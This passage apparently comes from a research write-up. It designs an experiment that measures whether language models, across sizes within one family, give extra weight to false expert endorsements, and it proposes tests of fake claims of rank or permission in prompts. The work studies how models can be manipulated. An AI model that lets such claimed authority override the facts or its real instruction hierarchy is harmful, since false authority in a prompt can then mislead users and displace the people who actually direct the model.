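A proper test needs one model family, such as Qwen 2.5, that comes in many sizes, with base and instruction-tuned versions of each. Researchers would first measure how fast each model learns from its prompt, using harmless tasks with arbitrary labels and 1 to 64 examples. These tasks should not mention experts or false claims, so that learning speed is measured separately from susceptibility.

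Each model would then answer the same factual questions under several conditions, with the added sentence always in the same place:

| Addition to the question | What the model's answer would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How strongly it favours the truth to begin with |
| An expert is present but endorses nothing | The effect of the social setting |
| A random person endorses an answer | The effect of a bare suggestion |
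| An expert endorses the same answer in the same words | The effect of the suggestion and the authority together |

The difference between the last two rows is the effect of authority. The researchers should measure it both as a change in answers and as a shift in log probability, and correct for the more extreme probabilities that tuned models often give.

The endorsed answer should be right half the time, because a test with only false endorsements would give a perfect score to a model that ignored all experts, and such a model would be a poor assistant. The analysis should compare the number of wrong answers corrected by true endorsements with the number of right answers overturned by false ones. Some prompts should also include a reason to doubt the endorsement, such as an expert from an irrelevant field, to show whether larger models use that information to discount the claim.

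The test would need roughly 1,500 questions per condition to distinguish a 9-point authority effect in one model from a 4-point effect in another, if about half the answers change. Using the same questions for both models would reduce that number.

Within a model family, larger models will probably also learn faster from examples, so a larger authority effect in them would not by itself confirm the argument. The researchers would also need to compare models of the same size that learn from examples at different rates, such as versions saved at different points in training. If the argument is right, the faster learners will give more weight to an expert than to a random person. If they don't, faster learning from examples is not what makes false authority work.

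False claims about permission and identity need a separate test. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a harmless one, in which a single user message contains two conflicting instructions, one attributed to a chief executive and the other to an intern. A second test could put the same conflict between a real developer instruction and a real user message. Running both tests at every model size would show whether larger models respond more to claimed rank, to the tags that actually mark authority, or to both.
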